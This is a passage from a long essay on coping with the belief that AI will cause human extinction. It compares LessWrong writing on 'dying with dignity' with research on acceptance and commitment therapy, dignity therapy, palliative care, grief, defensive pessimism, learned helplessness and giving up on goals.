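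Valentine, another LessWrong author, argues that people have to escape their panic before they can help. If someone's body is reacting to an emergency but her survival doesn't depend on the next few minutes, Valentine says, she isn't perceiving reality accurately. Valentine's practical advice is to keep returning to simple bodily sensations, such as the feet and breath. Ruby values this advice but doubts that people must always calm down before they can do useful work.

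Mayer's peace puzzles Ruby more. Ruby wants to be at peace with the unpleasant feelings but not with the state of the world, and thinks it appropriate to feel bad while the world is in danger. A person who accepts feelings so that they will hurt less is also still struggling against them, though Ruby finds that this sometimes works anyway. Hayes and colleagues don't count it as acceptance when clients let a feeling stay because they expect that to make it go away eventually. By their standard, Maya's minute with her dread would have failed if she had then put off ringing her sister until the dread was gone, but not merely because the dread was still there.

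### Values and dignity points

Ruby's "value" is closer to a quantity of good things than to a value in ACT. People can "harvest" it now or "sow" it for the future, and the guide's advice is to gather as much as they can. Ruby recalls reading about a man who wanted to travel the world but couldn't afford it. He mostly wanted to try the food, so he often ate at foreign restaurants in his own city. An ACT therapist would say he was acting fully on his curiosity, whereas for Ruby he got part of what he wanted and missed the rest. That part is still worth having, just as the last $1,000 is worth keeping after a fire destroys the other $999,000 of a million.

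The guide is closer to Yudkowsky's view than its use of therapy suggests, because Ruby still takes into account what is lost. Most of the value at stake lies in the future, and Ruby keeps working for the small chance of securing it. Ruby also agrees that when the odds are very poor and an hour's work adds little, people should work less and spend more time enjoying what they have.

Dignity points and ACT's values both give a person something to work for when she expects to lose, but she earns dignity points only by improving humanity's odds. Suppose Maya spends a year writing honest briefings that nobody reads, and she could have found this out with a phone call. She has acted on her value all year but earned no points on Yudkowsky's scale. If she spends Sunday with her sister, she also acts on a value, but she earns no points unless the rest makes her work better. The values approach is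 kinder to her and covers parts of her life that have nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky's measure is better for choosing between projects because it requires her to consider their effects. She could get some of the same discipline in ACT by choosing "being useful" as a value, since she can't act on that for long without checking whether she is.

Ruby thinks that aiming for dignity points, rather than playing to one's outs, also gives a researcher less reason to deceive herself about the odds. If Yudkowsky is right that most people need a plan that feels at least 70% likely to work, she may find one for earning a dignity point but not for saving the world. Ruby suspects that some people who play to their outs are really aiming to play them as well as possible, which amounts to pursuing dignity.

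### What the trials show

ACBS now lists more than 1,500 randomised trials of ACT, with over 119,000 participants. *The empirical status of acceptance and commitment therapy* (Gloster, Walder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 meta-analyses covering 12,477 people. ACT helped with every condition examined, including anxiety, depression, substance use and chronic pain. It generally did better than waiting lists, placebos, usual care and most other active treatments, but not cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is the standard talking therapy, in which people test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do.

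The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the therapy is compared with. *A cross-cultural incremental effects meta-analysis of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression* (Borgogna, Owen and colleagues, 2026) combined 263 studies with 21,830 participants. The table gives the average reduction in depression, in standard deviations.

| Aim of the therapy | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|
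| To treat depression | Waiting list or similar | 1.10 |
| To treat something else | Waiting list or similar | 0.61 |
| To treat depression | Another treatment or activity | 0.35 |

An effect of 1.10 means that the average person who received ACT did better than about 86% of the people still waiting for treatment. An effect of 0.35 means that the average person did better than about 64% of those who received something else. Much of the larger effect may therefore come from receiving any attention and care.

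In *Don’t Chase Mood. Build a Life*, Hayes is most excited by the middle row, where depression fell even when therapists were treating something else. He takes this as a reason to build a life instead of chasing a better mood. The result fits his theory, but we would also expect it if people became less depressed once their pain or illness was easier to manage.

Direct comparisons have not shown ACT to be clearly better than CBT. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of acceptance- and mindfulness-based interventions* (Haller, Breilmann and colleagues, 2021) found the two comparable for anxiety disorders. For depression, the psychologist Williams and his co-authors found the evidence too noisy for a firm conclusion, though what signal there was favoured CBT. Williams says in the University of Kansas' *Review of trials comparing depression therapies ACT and CBT* (2023) that nobody could read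 their paper and conclude that ACT is probably better.

Critics also distrust the trials. Öst (2014), in *The efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, examined 60 of them and found an average effect of 0.42, down from 0.68 in his review six years earlier, with no significant improvement in the trials' methods. Against other cognitive or behavioural treatments, the effect was only 0.16, which could have been chance. Atkins (2017), in *Departing from the essential features*, disputes his review and points out that an earlier meta-analysis had found ACT better than CBT overall. But Borgogna and colleagues, with far more data, also found weaker effects in the better studies. More recently, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of acceptance and commitment therapy on psychological and health-related outcomes*, judged that none of 22 trials with stroke patients had a low risk of bias.

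For someone like Maya, it matters most whether the therapy changes what people do. *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility*, a 2026 review of 60 trials in chronic pain, found that people became more accepting and more flexible, but it found no statistically significant effects on values or committed action. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, so they don't show that the therapy's work on values and action fails, but that work has less support than the work on feelings.

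All these trials concern ordinary anxiety, depression, pain and illness, and none tests ACT on people who believe that the world will end. The nearest cases are people in real danger, such as cancer patients. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 trials with 711 distressed patients, and found that ACT reduced their anxiety by 0.41 and their depression by 0.45. This is evidence against the idea that ACT works only when the fear is unfounded. But the trials measured how patients felt, and a researcher also needs to know whether she will still notice if her project is failing.

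The results give her no strong reason to prefer ACT to CBT. She might choose ACT to avoid spending her sessions on whether AI is dangerous. But a good CBT therapist could also avoid debating her p(doom) and work on the thought that she is useless, or on how many evenings she spends on forecasts.

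## Is terminal illness a good model?

Some writers on AI risk compare the world's situation to a terminal illness. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby's best analogy is having a terminally ill loved one with perhaps a few years left. No known treatment works, though there might be "some crazy new experimental treatment" that Ruby could find or even develop. But everyone has the illness, including Ruby. The diagnosis is more crushing because Ruby used to expect that technology would let people live for thousands of years. Ruby's wife wrote to their baby daughter that they could offer her "a house filled with love", though perhaps not a good world.

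In 2021, a LessWrong commenter took the comparison further by proposing "civilizational hospice", assuming for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky was right. Hospices try to keep dying people comfortable instead of curing them. The commenter suggested doing the same for humanity once nobody can delay the end any longer, by working on causes that help people now, such as preventing malaria. The commenter also argued against despair, because if humanity is doomed, it always was, and people have enjoyed their lives anyway.

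### Dying with dignity in law and medicine

"Death with dignity" was a political phrase long before Yudkowsky used it. In 1994 voters in Oregon approved the Death with Dignity Act, which took effect in 1997. It allows an adult who is expected to die within six months to ask for a lethal drug, which she must take herself. Two doctors must confirm her prognosis and her ability to make the decision. People also use the phrase more loosely, for example when a patient refuses another round of chemotherapy and goes home to die.

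In each case the patient has stopped trying to live as long as possible, so Yudkowsky's title misled readers who knew the phrase from these debates. A patient in Oregon may gain dignity by giving up her last few weeks, but on Yudkowsky's scale a person gains none by giving up time she could have used to improve humanity's odds of survival.

The hospice commenter also suggests, perhaps half joking, that a "clean" death for civilisation might mean encouraging other threats to humanity, such as nuclear proliferation, so that AI can't fill the universe with something worse. Under Oregon's law, only the patient can ask to die, and a spouse or doctor can't ask for her. By that standard, the suggestion fails because nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, most of whom don't think they are dying.

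Doctors who study dignity define it more broadly. The Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues ask dying patients about a list of 25 possible troubles, including being a burden, losing their privacy and no longer feeling like themselves. It also covers being unable to fight the illness mentally and being unable to accept things as they are, so a patient may need help with either or both. This sense of dignity fits Yudkowsky's proposal better than the legal one does, because it doesn't require anyone to stop fighting.

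### What dignity therapy achieved

Chochinov also developed a short treatment called dignity therapy. A therapist shows the patient a list of questions, such as when she felt most alive, what she is proudest of and what she hopes for the people she loves. A few days later they record a conversation of about an hour. The therapist has it typed up and edited, reads the result back to the patient so she can correct it, and gives her the final version to leave to whomever she likes.

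*Dignity Therapy* (Chochinov, Hack and colleagues, 2005) reports the first trial of this therapy, with 100 terminally ill patients in Canada and Australia. Afterwards, 91% were satisfied, 76% reported a greater sense of dignity and 47% reported a stronger will to live. Their depression and suffering also eased slightly. But the study had no comparison group, so any sympathetic conversation might have helped the patients just as much.

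Chochinov then led a much stricter test, *Effect of Dignity Therapy on Distress and End-of-Life Experience* (2011, reprinted 2013). The researchers randomly assigned 441 patients to dignity therapy, to ordinary palliative care (which relieves symptoms and supports the patient), or to conversations of similar length about their illness and symptoms. They could analyse only 326, because many of the others died or became too ill to finish. They found no significant differences between the groups on the main measures, which covered depression, anxiety, hopelessness and the desire for death.

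The patients who had dignity therapy still rated it as more helpful, at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the other conversations and 3.5 for ordinary care. They were also more likely to say that it had increased their sense of dignity and would help their families. But they knew which treatment they had received, and they may have been grateful for the attention. On average, they were neutral about whether it had strengthened their will to live, as were those who had simply talked about their illness.

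The researchers attribute the lack of an effect on distress partly to how little distress the patients had at the start. On average, patients initially rated each of the 25 troubles below 3 ("a problem") on a scale of 1 to 5, even though their doctors expected them to live for six months at most. These patients weren't typical of the dying, since many others were too ill to take part or declined, but they are good evidence that people can be close to death without being overwhelmed by distress.

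A later trial, *Effects of dignity therapy on psychological distress and wellbeing*, enrolled only patients who were already distressed. Distress stayed the same in patients who received dignity therapy and rose in those who didn't. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 68 patients in three groups and needs repeating.

### Comfort alongside treatment

In the hospice comment, comfort is something to turn to once a cure is out of reach. Many doctors now offer palliative care much earlier, largely because of a trial that Temel, Greer and colleagues reported in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2010). They randomly assigned 151 patients in Boston, all recently diagnosed with lung cancer that had spread, to normal cancer treatment either alone or with palliative care. At least once a month, the second group saw a palliative care specialist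 who treated their symptoms, asked about their goals and helped them make decisions.

| Outcome | With early palliative care | Cancer treatment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life after 12 weeks (0 to 136) | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Patients with symptoms of depression after 12 weeks | 16% | 38% |
| Patients who had aggressive care near death | 33% | 54% |
| Median survival | 11.6 months | 8.9 months |

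"Aggressive care" meant chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, or entering a hospice in the last three days or not at all. The patients who had less of it lived longer, so their comfort didn't shorten their lives. Extra antidepressants don't explain the difference in mood, because the two groups received new ones equally often.

Later trials have been less impressive. *The benefits of early palliative care on psychological well-being* (Haroen, Maulana and colleagues, 2025) combined about two dozen of them and found slightly less anxiety, slightly better quality of life and no significant overall change in depression. *Timing Matters* (Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 trials and counted 32 with meaningful benefits, but only a few in which patients lived longer. In *Nurse‐Led Screening‐Triggered Early Specialized Palliative Care Program*, another trial in advanced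 lung cancer, median survival was 12.1 months with the programme and 11.1 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That programme referred patients to a specialist only if screening suggested they needed one, so the trial tested a less intensive treatment than Temel's.

The survival benefit is therefore doubtful, but there is little sign that attending to comfort makes patients die sooner. This matters to a researcher who feels guilty about every evening off, because Temel's patients could have both comfort care and treatment. The result doesn't show how many evenings she should take off, though, since part of what helped the patients was relief from symptoms such as pain and breathlessness, which she doesn't have.

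### Living while preparing to die

The psychiatrist Gary Rodin and the palliative care doctor Camilla Zimmermann coined the term "double awareness" in 2008. In *"Double awareness" in psychotherapy for patients living with advanced cancer*, Colosimo, Nissim and colleagues define it as the capacity to be engaged in the world while preparing for impending death. A patient with double awareness might write her will in the morning and argue with her son about his homework in the afternoon.

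McConnell, Miljanovski and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring double awareness in patients with advanced cancer*, have drafted a questionnaire with separate scores for engaging in life and for contemplating death. They regard high scores on both as the best way of coping. A patient who scores high on only one may be stuck, either thinking of little but death or refusing to think about it. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that people with more double awareness do better. The researchers tested the wording of their questions on five patients, and they describe the link between double awareness and other outcomes as only theoretical.

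A therapy built around double awareness, Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM), has had more testing. It usually takes three to six sessions, in which patients discuss their symptoms and doctors, their relationships, what gives their life meaning, and death. Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, randomly assigned 305 patients with advanced cancer to CALM or usual care. After six months, the CALM group was less depressed by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect, and better prepared for the end of life. CALM also reduced anxiety about death in patients who had started with a moderate amount, but the researchers found no such benefit for those who had started with the least or the most.

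Usual care is an easy comparison to beat. A German trial of 206 patients compared CALM with ordinary supportive therapy instead. *Reduction of death anxiety in patients with advanced cancer in short-term psychotherapy* reports that both groups improved and neither did significantly better than the other. Talking to a sympathetic professional may matter more than the particular topics in CALM.

Doctors have a simpler version of the same advice. *Hope for the best prepare for the worst* (2003), by the physicians Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill, encourages them to talk about both with seriously ill patients, so that a patient can hope for remission and still plan for death. In a sample conversation in *Case and Commentary* (2005), a doctor asks a patient what he would hope for if this were the end. The man would like to be at home with his wife, without much pain. The doctor then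 plans to ask what might happen, and what choices the man would have in each case. By the end of such a talk, the patient has several hopes, some of which don't depend on a cure.

### Does it help to know?

Ruby thinks people should confront the prospect of doom even when it hurts. Doctors face a similar question when deciding how plainly to state a prognosis. *Prognostic awareness in terminally ill cancer patients* finds mixed evidence on whether patients who know they are dying have more anxiety, more depression or a worse quality of life.

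Most such studies would be hard to interpret even if they agreed. Patients who know their prognosis may be sicker, which would make them look more distressed. They may also be calmer people who felt able to ask. A doctor who explains the prognosis well may also be better at treating pain.

For *Double awareness* (2022), Burgers, van den Bent and colleagues interviewed 46 Dutch patients aged 23 to 44 with advanced cancer and no reasonable hope of a cure. Some avoided learning their life expectancy because they feared they would organise their lives around a date of death. Six of the 46 thought their treatment was meant to cure them.

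A patient who chooses not to hear her prognosis mostly puts her own plans at risk, and her doctor still knows it. If a whole society avoids thinking about AI risk, no one is in the doctor's position. That is a reason for enough people to understand the danger well, but it doesn't oblige any particular person to study it every day.

### Grief without fixed stages

In *On Death and Dying* (1969), the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described five stages in how dying patients react: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She based them on interviews, mostly about the patients' own deaths. The stages later became a popular account of how people grieve for others, and many people now believe that everyone must go through all five in order.

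Bereaved people don't generally go through the five stages of grief in order. In 2007 Paul Maciejewski and colleagues published a study of 233 people who had lost a close relative, usually a spouse, to natural causes. Acceptance was the most common response even in the early months, when it should have been rare if it came last. The most common painful response was yearning, which isn't among the five stages. The average levels of disbelief, yearning, anger and depression did peak in that order, but averages can follow a sequence even if few individuals do. George Bonanno and colleagues followed 205 older people from before the death of a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards, and found that nearly half had little depression at any point.

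The stages come up in discussions of AI too. One LessWrong commenter thought that people's reactions to doom were just the classic stages, and counted trying to do something about it as anger and bargaining. Another replied that the stages don't all happen, or happen in order. The reply is right, but a larger problem is that "bargaining" is the wrong word for trying to prevent a disaster. A patient who promises God to give up smoking may get no answer, whereas asking a senator to regulate AI may actually lead to a regulation. Someone who thinks of acceptance as the mature final stage could stop trying and mistake that for progress.

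Someone who never gets angry hasn't missed a necessary step. Duleba's grieving practice suits people who feel grief about the future, but those who feel little grief don't need to look for it.

### A disputed diagnosis

Doctors base a cancer prognosis on what happened to thousands of similar patients, but they often get individual cases wrong. In the large dignity therapy trial, doctors expected every patient to live for six months at most. Half died within about 110 days, but roughly a quarter lived for more than 235. Few people would have disputed that these patients were dying, even though the doctors were wrong about when many of them would die.

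A commenter on Ruby's guide found comparisons with cancer odd because there is no record of superhuman AI destroying a civilisation, no physical law predicts it, and experts are far from agreeing that it will happen. Others replied that the default course leads to extinction whether or not most people see it. They may be right, but a pessimist about AI who asks for a second opinion may be told the chance of extinction is 5%, whereas a terminally ill patient would usually get the same answer again.

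This changes how much harm mistaken acceptance would do. A patient who enters a hospice and then improves can leave and start treatment again. If everyone who works on AI risk switched to comforting people while humanity still had a 20% chance of survival, they might not be able to make up for the lost time.

The disagreement also makes a pessimist lonelier than most patients. When a woman has cancer, her friends bring her meals and ask about her scans, but a man who thinks AI will kill everyone may have friends who think he is exaggerating. He needs people who take his fear seriously more than a patient does, and he is less likely to find them at a hospital.

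### Patients who might find a cure

Unlike cancer, AI development continues only if people decide to continue it. Ruby complains that humanity is doomed "because people were incapable of not doing something", but those people could still stop. The patients in this analogy also include the scientists who might find a treatment and the politicians who could fund it.

The hospice commenter reaches a different conclusion by treating work on extinction as having no value. If that were right, preventing malaria would be the better choice. But the researcher whose career would raise humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 2.001% would save an expected 80,000 lives. If she instead earned and gave away $1 million, she would save about 200, since the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Her research is therefore 400 times as valuable if she is right about its effect. She should switch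 only if she thinks the chance of that effect is below 1 in 400, assuming her research otherwise does nothing.

She may well think so, since she can't measure such a tiny effect. But a low chance of survival wouldn't settle the matter. The commenter grants that delaying a dangerous AI by even a year would be worth a lot.

The comparison is also misleading because stopping harms different people in the two cases. A patient who refuses more chemotherapy mainly gives up her own chance of living longer, while a researcher who gives up lowers her own chance only slightly, and the rest of the loss falls on everyone else. She is still free to leave a job that is making her ill, but she can't appeal to a patient's right to refuse treatment if she is deciding for humanity.

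### Nobody left to remember

A 56-year-old woman in the dignity therapy trial wanted her family to know that "I'm okay with dying and they must move on". Much of the comfort that dying people find depends, like hers, on other people living on. At least four of the therapy's nine questions assume that someone will be alive to remember the patient, take her advice or fulfil her hopes. As Ruby says, people who expect extinction can't have the satisfaction of knowing that those they care about will carry on.

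In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people depend more than they realise on the "afterlife", by which he means other people living on after we die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. He thinks most people would lose interest in many of their projects. Someone looking for a cancer cure that may take fifty years to find would have little reason to keep working on it. Novelists and historians might also lose heart, because they see themselves as part of something that will continue.

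Scheffler uses a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, to answer the objection that these people are only upset about the violent deaths of those they love. In the novel, nobody can have babies any more, but everyone alive lives out a natural life. He expects that people would still despair. If so, they need there to be future people, including strangers who haven't been born. We all know that we will die, yet most of us find our lives worth living. If we would find them much less worth living with no one to come after us, then in one respect the existence of those strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

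Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would react, and they might adapt better than he expects. In a reply in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that many things, such as music and friendship, would keep their value because people enjoy them for their own sake. A dying patient may enjoy a concert without thinking about who will hear the orchestra next year.

Even if Scheffler is only partly right, palliative care has less to offer people who expect extinction than people who expect only their own death, because nobody can assure them that their work will continue or that their children will be all right. But his argument also gives them a reason to keep trying. The asteroid makes cancer research seem pointless because there will be nobody to cure, but it would make work on deflecting the asteroid seem more important than ever, because the value of so much else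 depends on it.

### Borrowing from younger patients

The young adults whom Burgers and colleagues interviewed resemble AI pessimists more closely than hospice patients do. Many had lived with cancer for years. They had jobs and small children, and some were on new drugs whose long-term effects nobody knew. They had to plan for an early death and for the possibility that they would still be alive at 50.

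Almost half said that cancer shouldn't define their lives. For each big decision, one man with a brain tumour first asks himself, "which decision would I have made if I did not have this tumor?" and then what he chooses now that he does have one. Another had discussed euthanasia with his doctor early on, and thought of the plan as something on a bookshelf that he could take down if he needed it. A young woman married while still a student because she didn't know how much time she had.

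AI pessimists can copy much of this, but they are preparing for an outcome in which their heirs die too, so a will is no use. They can still say what they want to say to their parents or bring forward a wedding, and neither will seem foolish if the world survives. They can also use the parts of dignity therapy about when someone felt most alive and what she still needs to tell people, because these don't require survivors.

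The man's two questions are also useful to a 25-year-old who puts p(doom) at 60% and is considering a four-year degree. She can first ask whether she would do the degree if AI posed no danger, and then whether the danger changes her answer. The danger may not change her answer if she would enjoy the four years, but it probably should if she expects to hate them and wants only the salary she would earn in 2045.

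## Does expecting failure sustain effort?

Unlike a dying patient, who can live well without trying to cure herself, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone still has to work. The essays disagree about whether people can keep working with that expectation. The short summary of "Death with Dignity" says that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, and Sabien thinks people need a plan they expect to work. Mayer says a person can be certain of failure and still work hard. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments that bear on these claims.

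### Expecting to fail and feeling powerless

Believing "we will probably lose" is different from believing "nothing I do matters", though people often express the two together. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, define control by comparing the chance of an outcome if you act with its chance if you don't. You have some control if the two differ, and none if they are equal whatever you do.

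A student might have a 10% chance of passing an exam if she doesn't study and a 30% chance if she does. She should expect to fail, but she has a lot of control over the result. An airline passenger should expect to land safely even though he has almost no control. A researcher who could raise humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 2.001% has some control in this sense, though far too little for her ever to notice. She is right to expect failure but, strictly speaking, wrong to think that nothing she does matters. Experiments on expecting failure have had very different results from experiments on believing that one's actions don't matter.

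### Students who expect the worst and do well

Some people prepare for a test by assuming it will go badly and going over everything that could go wrong. The psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor named this habit defensive pessimism. For *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies* (Norem and Cantor, 1986), they gave a questionnaire to 1,027 students and picked 35 strong optimists and 34 strong defensive pessimists, all with good grades. Before a timed anagram test, these students rated how well they expected to do compared with others, on a scale from 1 to 11. The optimists predicted 7.5 on average and the pessimists 6.7, but the two groups solved about the same number of anagrams.

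The experimenters then falsely told half of each group that they had done well and the other half that they had done badly. Optimists who thought they had failed reported having much less control over the result than optimists who thought they had succeeded. The pessimists' ratings of their control didn't differ significantly between success and failure. They had expected to do worse, but they still treated the result as their own doing. They were also just as pleased by success as the optimists were.

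In a second paper that year, *Defensive pessimism* (1986), Norem and Cantor showed that interfering with the strategy made performance worse. Guth (2018) explains in *Defensive Pessimism and Goal Setting* that the interference was encouragement. Defensive pessimists who were told they should expect to do well became more anxious and did worse, but the same remark didn't have this effect on optimists.

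*Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) reviews later experiments that interfered in other ways. Defensive pessimists did worse after distraction, relaxation or an improvement in mood. Outside the laboratory, they reported more progress on their own goals over several weeks when researchers prompted them to think through what they were doing. Optimists did worse when they had to dwell on what might happen.

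In *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*, Seery, West and colleagues (2008) asked 58 students, 27 of them defensive pessimists, to imagine a coming test going badly, imagine it going well, or picture something relaxing. The students then had 15 seconds per question to find a word that links three others, such as "ball" for "base", "snow" and "dance". Defensive pessimists who had imagined failing showed the strongest bodily signs of threat during the test, but the exercise also seems to have made them careful. Only 17% of them made a wrong guess, compared with 80% of those who had pictured something relaxing. They didn't get significantly more answers right, though, and each group had only about nine defensive pessimists.

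Norem's example of an anxious traveller shows how this kind of worry can help outside a test. The traveller imagines that the airline will lose the suitcase with her suit and her presentation in it, so she packs a spare suit and a copy of the presentation in her hand luggage. Each disaster she imagines is specific, lies in the future and suggests something to do, whereas "everyone will die" suggests no action. An AI policy analyst would get more from imagining that a legislator's staff will stop reading her briefing after the first page, because she can then rewrite that page.

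### What it costs, and who was left out

Defensive pessimism is unpleasant and may have lasting drawbacks. In 1989 Cantor and Norem reported that by their third year of college, defensive pessimists had slightly lower grades and much more stress than optimists. Norem later doubted that the strategy caused these differences, because the study hadn't accounted for how stressed the students were at the start.

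A later study followed defensive pessimists, equally anxious students who didn't use the strategy, and optimists from their first year until a year after graduation. The defensive pessimists' self-esteem rose until it almost matched the optimists', while that of the other anxious students fell. Comparing them with other anxious students is fairer than comparing them with optimists, since an anxious person can't simply choose to be calm. But nobody assigned the students to their strategies, so those who used defensive pessimism may have been more capable in other ways. *Associations between Profiles of Self-Esteem and Achievement Goals* (2019) still describes the strategy as harmful to emotional health in the long run.

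A more basic problem with applying these results to AI risk is that the studies screened out people with good reason to expect failure. Norem and Cantor chose only students who had done well in the past, and one of their questionnaire items is about expecting the worst "even though I know I will probably do OK". Seery and colleagues excluded "realistic" pessimists, whose poor record justified their low expectations. *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation* (2022) found that anxious defensive pessimists were as motivated to learn as optimists, but it also excluded realistic pessimists, by including only people who were satisfied with their courses.

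Someone who puts p(doom) at 95% after weighing the evidence sees her pessimism as realistic. Norem and Cantor worried that, after a run of failures, such a person's low expectations may become "merely realistic" and stop cushioning her against further failure, until she can't act at all. They proposed this as a possibility to study, not as a finding.

A defensive pessimist resembles the client in Pettit's example who, to be safe, assumes her builder will charge more than she expects. The strategy therefore suits someone who thinks AI will probably go well but plans carefully for the case in which it doesn't. An outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS in Singapore is closer to AI risk than an exam is, because the danger was shared and real. Norem cites a study in which defensive pessimists worried more about the disease than optimists did and took more of the precautions health authorities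 recommended. But people can partly protect themselves from a disease by washing their hands, even if nobody else does, whereas no private precaution protects anyone from extinction.

### Dogs that stopped trying

Research on learned helplessness is about the other belief, that one's actions make no difference. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, then graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. The first group received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group got the same shocks as a partner in the first, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks.

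A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to jump as readily as dogs that had not been shocked before. Six of the eight dogs that had no control over the earlier shocks never escaped. The typical helpless dog ran about at first, then lay down and whined until the shock ended. Pain alone can't explain the difference, because the dogs that could stop the earlier shocks had received the same ones.

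Maier and Seligman studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. A third of them never became helpless, and escaped as easily as untreated dogs once escape was possible. Helplessness had disappeared by 48 hours after a single session of shocks, but it was still present a week after repeated sessions.

Psychologists soon tried milder versions on people. In an experiment by Donald Hiroto, students heard a loud noise that some could turn off with a button and others couldn't. Later, they could all stop the noise by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other, but most of those who had lacked control earlier sat and listened. Hiroto also told half the students that success in the second task depended on skill and the other half that it depended on chance. Those told it was chance tended to do poorly whatever had happened to them earlier, so believing they lack control can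 discourage people even if they haven't experienced losing it.

Helplessness can also make evidence of success harder to notice. Some dogs that had received inescapable shocks jumped the barrier once and escaped, then lay down again on the next trial. Students who had heard inescapable noise needed to solve about seven anagrams in a row to notice that the letters were always scrambled in the same order, while other students needed about four. A researcher who has watched several projects fail could likewise miss the significance of one that works.

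### How the theory turned around

Maier and Seligman first thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, but in 2016 they reversed this explanation. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) explains that long exposure to something painful makes an animal passive without any learning. If the animal gets the chance, it learns that it has control, and this prevents the passivity.

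Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which rats receive shocks to the tail, which some of them can stop by turning a wheel. The shocks strongly activate a cluster of cells in the brainstem, the dorsal raphe nucleus, which makes the rats fearful and passive. When a rat detects that turning the wheel works, part of its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats still learned to stop the shocks but ended up as passive as rats with no control. When researchers activated it in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally.

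Experience of control also protected rats against later stress that they couldn't control. Rats that learned to stop shocks in adolescence were still protected as adults, eight weeks later. A second group was protected against the effects of being defeated by another rat, even though the defeat happened a week later and on a different floor.

Baratta and colleagues suggest that therapists should spend less time undoing helplessness and more time helping people recognise the control they have, though they call this step from rats to people speculative. In female rats, learning to stop the shocks gave no protection, apparently because the rats learned the response as a habit. The rats were protected when the researchers made them rely on the brain circuit that tracks whether an action works.

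If people are similar to the rats, a discouraged researcher would benefit from work whose effects she can see, such as fixing a tool that her colleagues use every day. The rats' protection carried over to other situations, so control over small things might make her less passive about large ones. But the rats whose cortex was artificially activated were protected even without control. A feeling of control may keep people going whether or not their work does any good, so it is poor evidence that a project is worth doing.

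The human experiments are much weaker than the animal ones. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* (2021) points out that volunteers can leave whenever they like, and that experimenters don't expose them to trauma or keep them for long. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* (2026) notes the criticism that unsolvable anagrams may make people stressed rather than helpless. In the five experiments of *Conditions under which college students cease learning* (2023), most students kept working on an unsolvable problem. Their mistake was the opposite of the dogs', because they could have spent the time on something they might learn from.

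### When the prize is large and the odds are poor

In expectancy-value theories of motivation, effort depends on how likely people think they are to succeed and how much they value success. The simplest version multiplies the two, so someone whose expected chance of success falls from 50% to 1% would have to value success fifty times as much to try just as hard. Humanity's survival is valuable enough to make up for almost any fall in the odds, but nobody feels eight billion times as strongly about eight billion lives as about one.

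In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom proposed a version for the workplace that divides expectancy into the chance that effort will lead to good performance and the extent to which good performance leads to the reward. The AI researcher may be 90% sure that if she works hard she will finish a sound experiment, and almost sure that the experiment won't save the world. Telling her that she is good at her job won't help, because she doesn't doubt that. She has to find a closer link between the experiment and something she wants, or want the experiment for its own sake.

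Poor prospects are linked to giving up, but less closely than the theory suggests. In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) combined 235 studies of how people change their goals when they run into difficulty. Factors that make a goal less attractive or attainable correlated only weakly with giving it up (0.14). The correlation was higher (0.36) for an "action crisis", in which setbacks pile up until a person is torn between carrying on and quitting. Feeling powerless had no significant correlation with giving up, but there were few studies, and the true correlation could be anywhere from weakly negative to fairly strongly positive.

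Confidence and success go together partly because success makes people confident. Guth cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo for the view that confidence is mainly a result of performance, not a cause of it. That would explain how defensive pessimists can do well without confidence. It also means researchers can't learn how much low expectations reduce effort just by comparing confident people with people who doubt themselves.

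Identity can sustain effort when the odds are poor. Riddell and colleagues cite evidence that people find it harder to drop goals that fit their interests and sense of who they are than goals they pursue under pressure. A person who thinks of herself as someone who works on the most important problem may therefore keep going with a 2% chance of success. The same attachment could also keep her on a project long after she should have left it.

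### Letting go and starting again

Persisting isn't always good for people, and some psychologists study what happens when people stop pursuing a goal. Riddell and colleagues treat letting go of a goal and taking up a new one as separate steps. The table shows how each step, and a general willingness to adapt one's goals, correlates with outcomes.

| Outcome | Letting a goal go | Taking up a new goal | Being flexible about goals |
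|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing, such as life satisfaction | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Distress, such as depression or anxiety | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Progress towards goals | −0.13 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.16 |

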